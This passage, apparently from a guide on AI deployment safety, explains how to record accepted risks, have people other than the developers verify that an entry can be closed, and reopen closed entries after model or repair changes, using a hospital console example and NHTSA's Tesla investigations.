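A record of acceptance should describe what could still happen, why the organisation considers it tolerable, who agreed and when somebody will review the decision. It shouldn't suggest that the problem has gone away. For example, CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that NHTSA closed a separate investigation in April 2026 into a feature that moves a car remotely over short distances. The incidents were infrequent and minor, and Tesla had issued fixes. NHTSA took no further action but noted that closing the investigation wasn't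 a finding that no defect existed.

A design team that closes its own entries has a conflict of interest, because an open entry can delay a release. Even without that pressure, people tend to test a repair only against the problem they had in mind. A developer who presses Stop on a large monitor and sees "stopping" may not think to repeat the test on the ward laptop.

The NRC's rule for validation tests is a reasonable model. It has people other than the original analysts check the data analysis, though they may work for the same organisation. An AI company could have the developer write up the evidence, a colleague from another team repeat the test, and the person accountable for the risk close the entry. The developers should still help plan the test, since they know where the software is fragile. This process takes time, so a small company might require it for its top two tiers and check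 only a sample of the rest.

### When to reopen a closed entry

An update should reopen an entry if it changes something that the closure depended on. The hospital can make this easy to judge by listing those conditions when it closes the entry:

| Entry | What the closure depends on | A change that should reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| D1: cut-off units | Every unit fits in its column | A new layout, or an AI that writes units in full |
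| D2: ambiguous mark | The console recognises when the AI has no data | A model that reports missing data in different words |
| D3: false "stopped" | The batch software checks for Stop before each change | Several batches running at once |
| D4: mixed dates | Both panes use one format | An AI that adds dates to its written explanations |

A model update alone needn't reopen D3, because the message comes from the batch software. An update is more likely to undo the repair to D2, which relies on how the AI expresses itself. Accepted risks need particular attention because a new model may make different errors. If the hospital tolerated a flaw because the old model rarely made mistakes on that kind of case, that reason may no longer hold.

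Any change to the repair should reopen the entry. After the recall, Tesla changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that begins when a driver switches Autopilot on. The change may have been an improvement, but evidence about the original version no longer fully applied, and NHTSA planned to evaluate the reasons for the change and its effects.

Where possible, the developer can keep an automated test for each closed entry and run all these tests on every new version, reserving trials with operators for entries whose conditions have changed. A credible new report of the same problem should reopen an entry even if its test still passes, because the operator may have encountered a situation the test doesn't cover.
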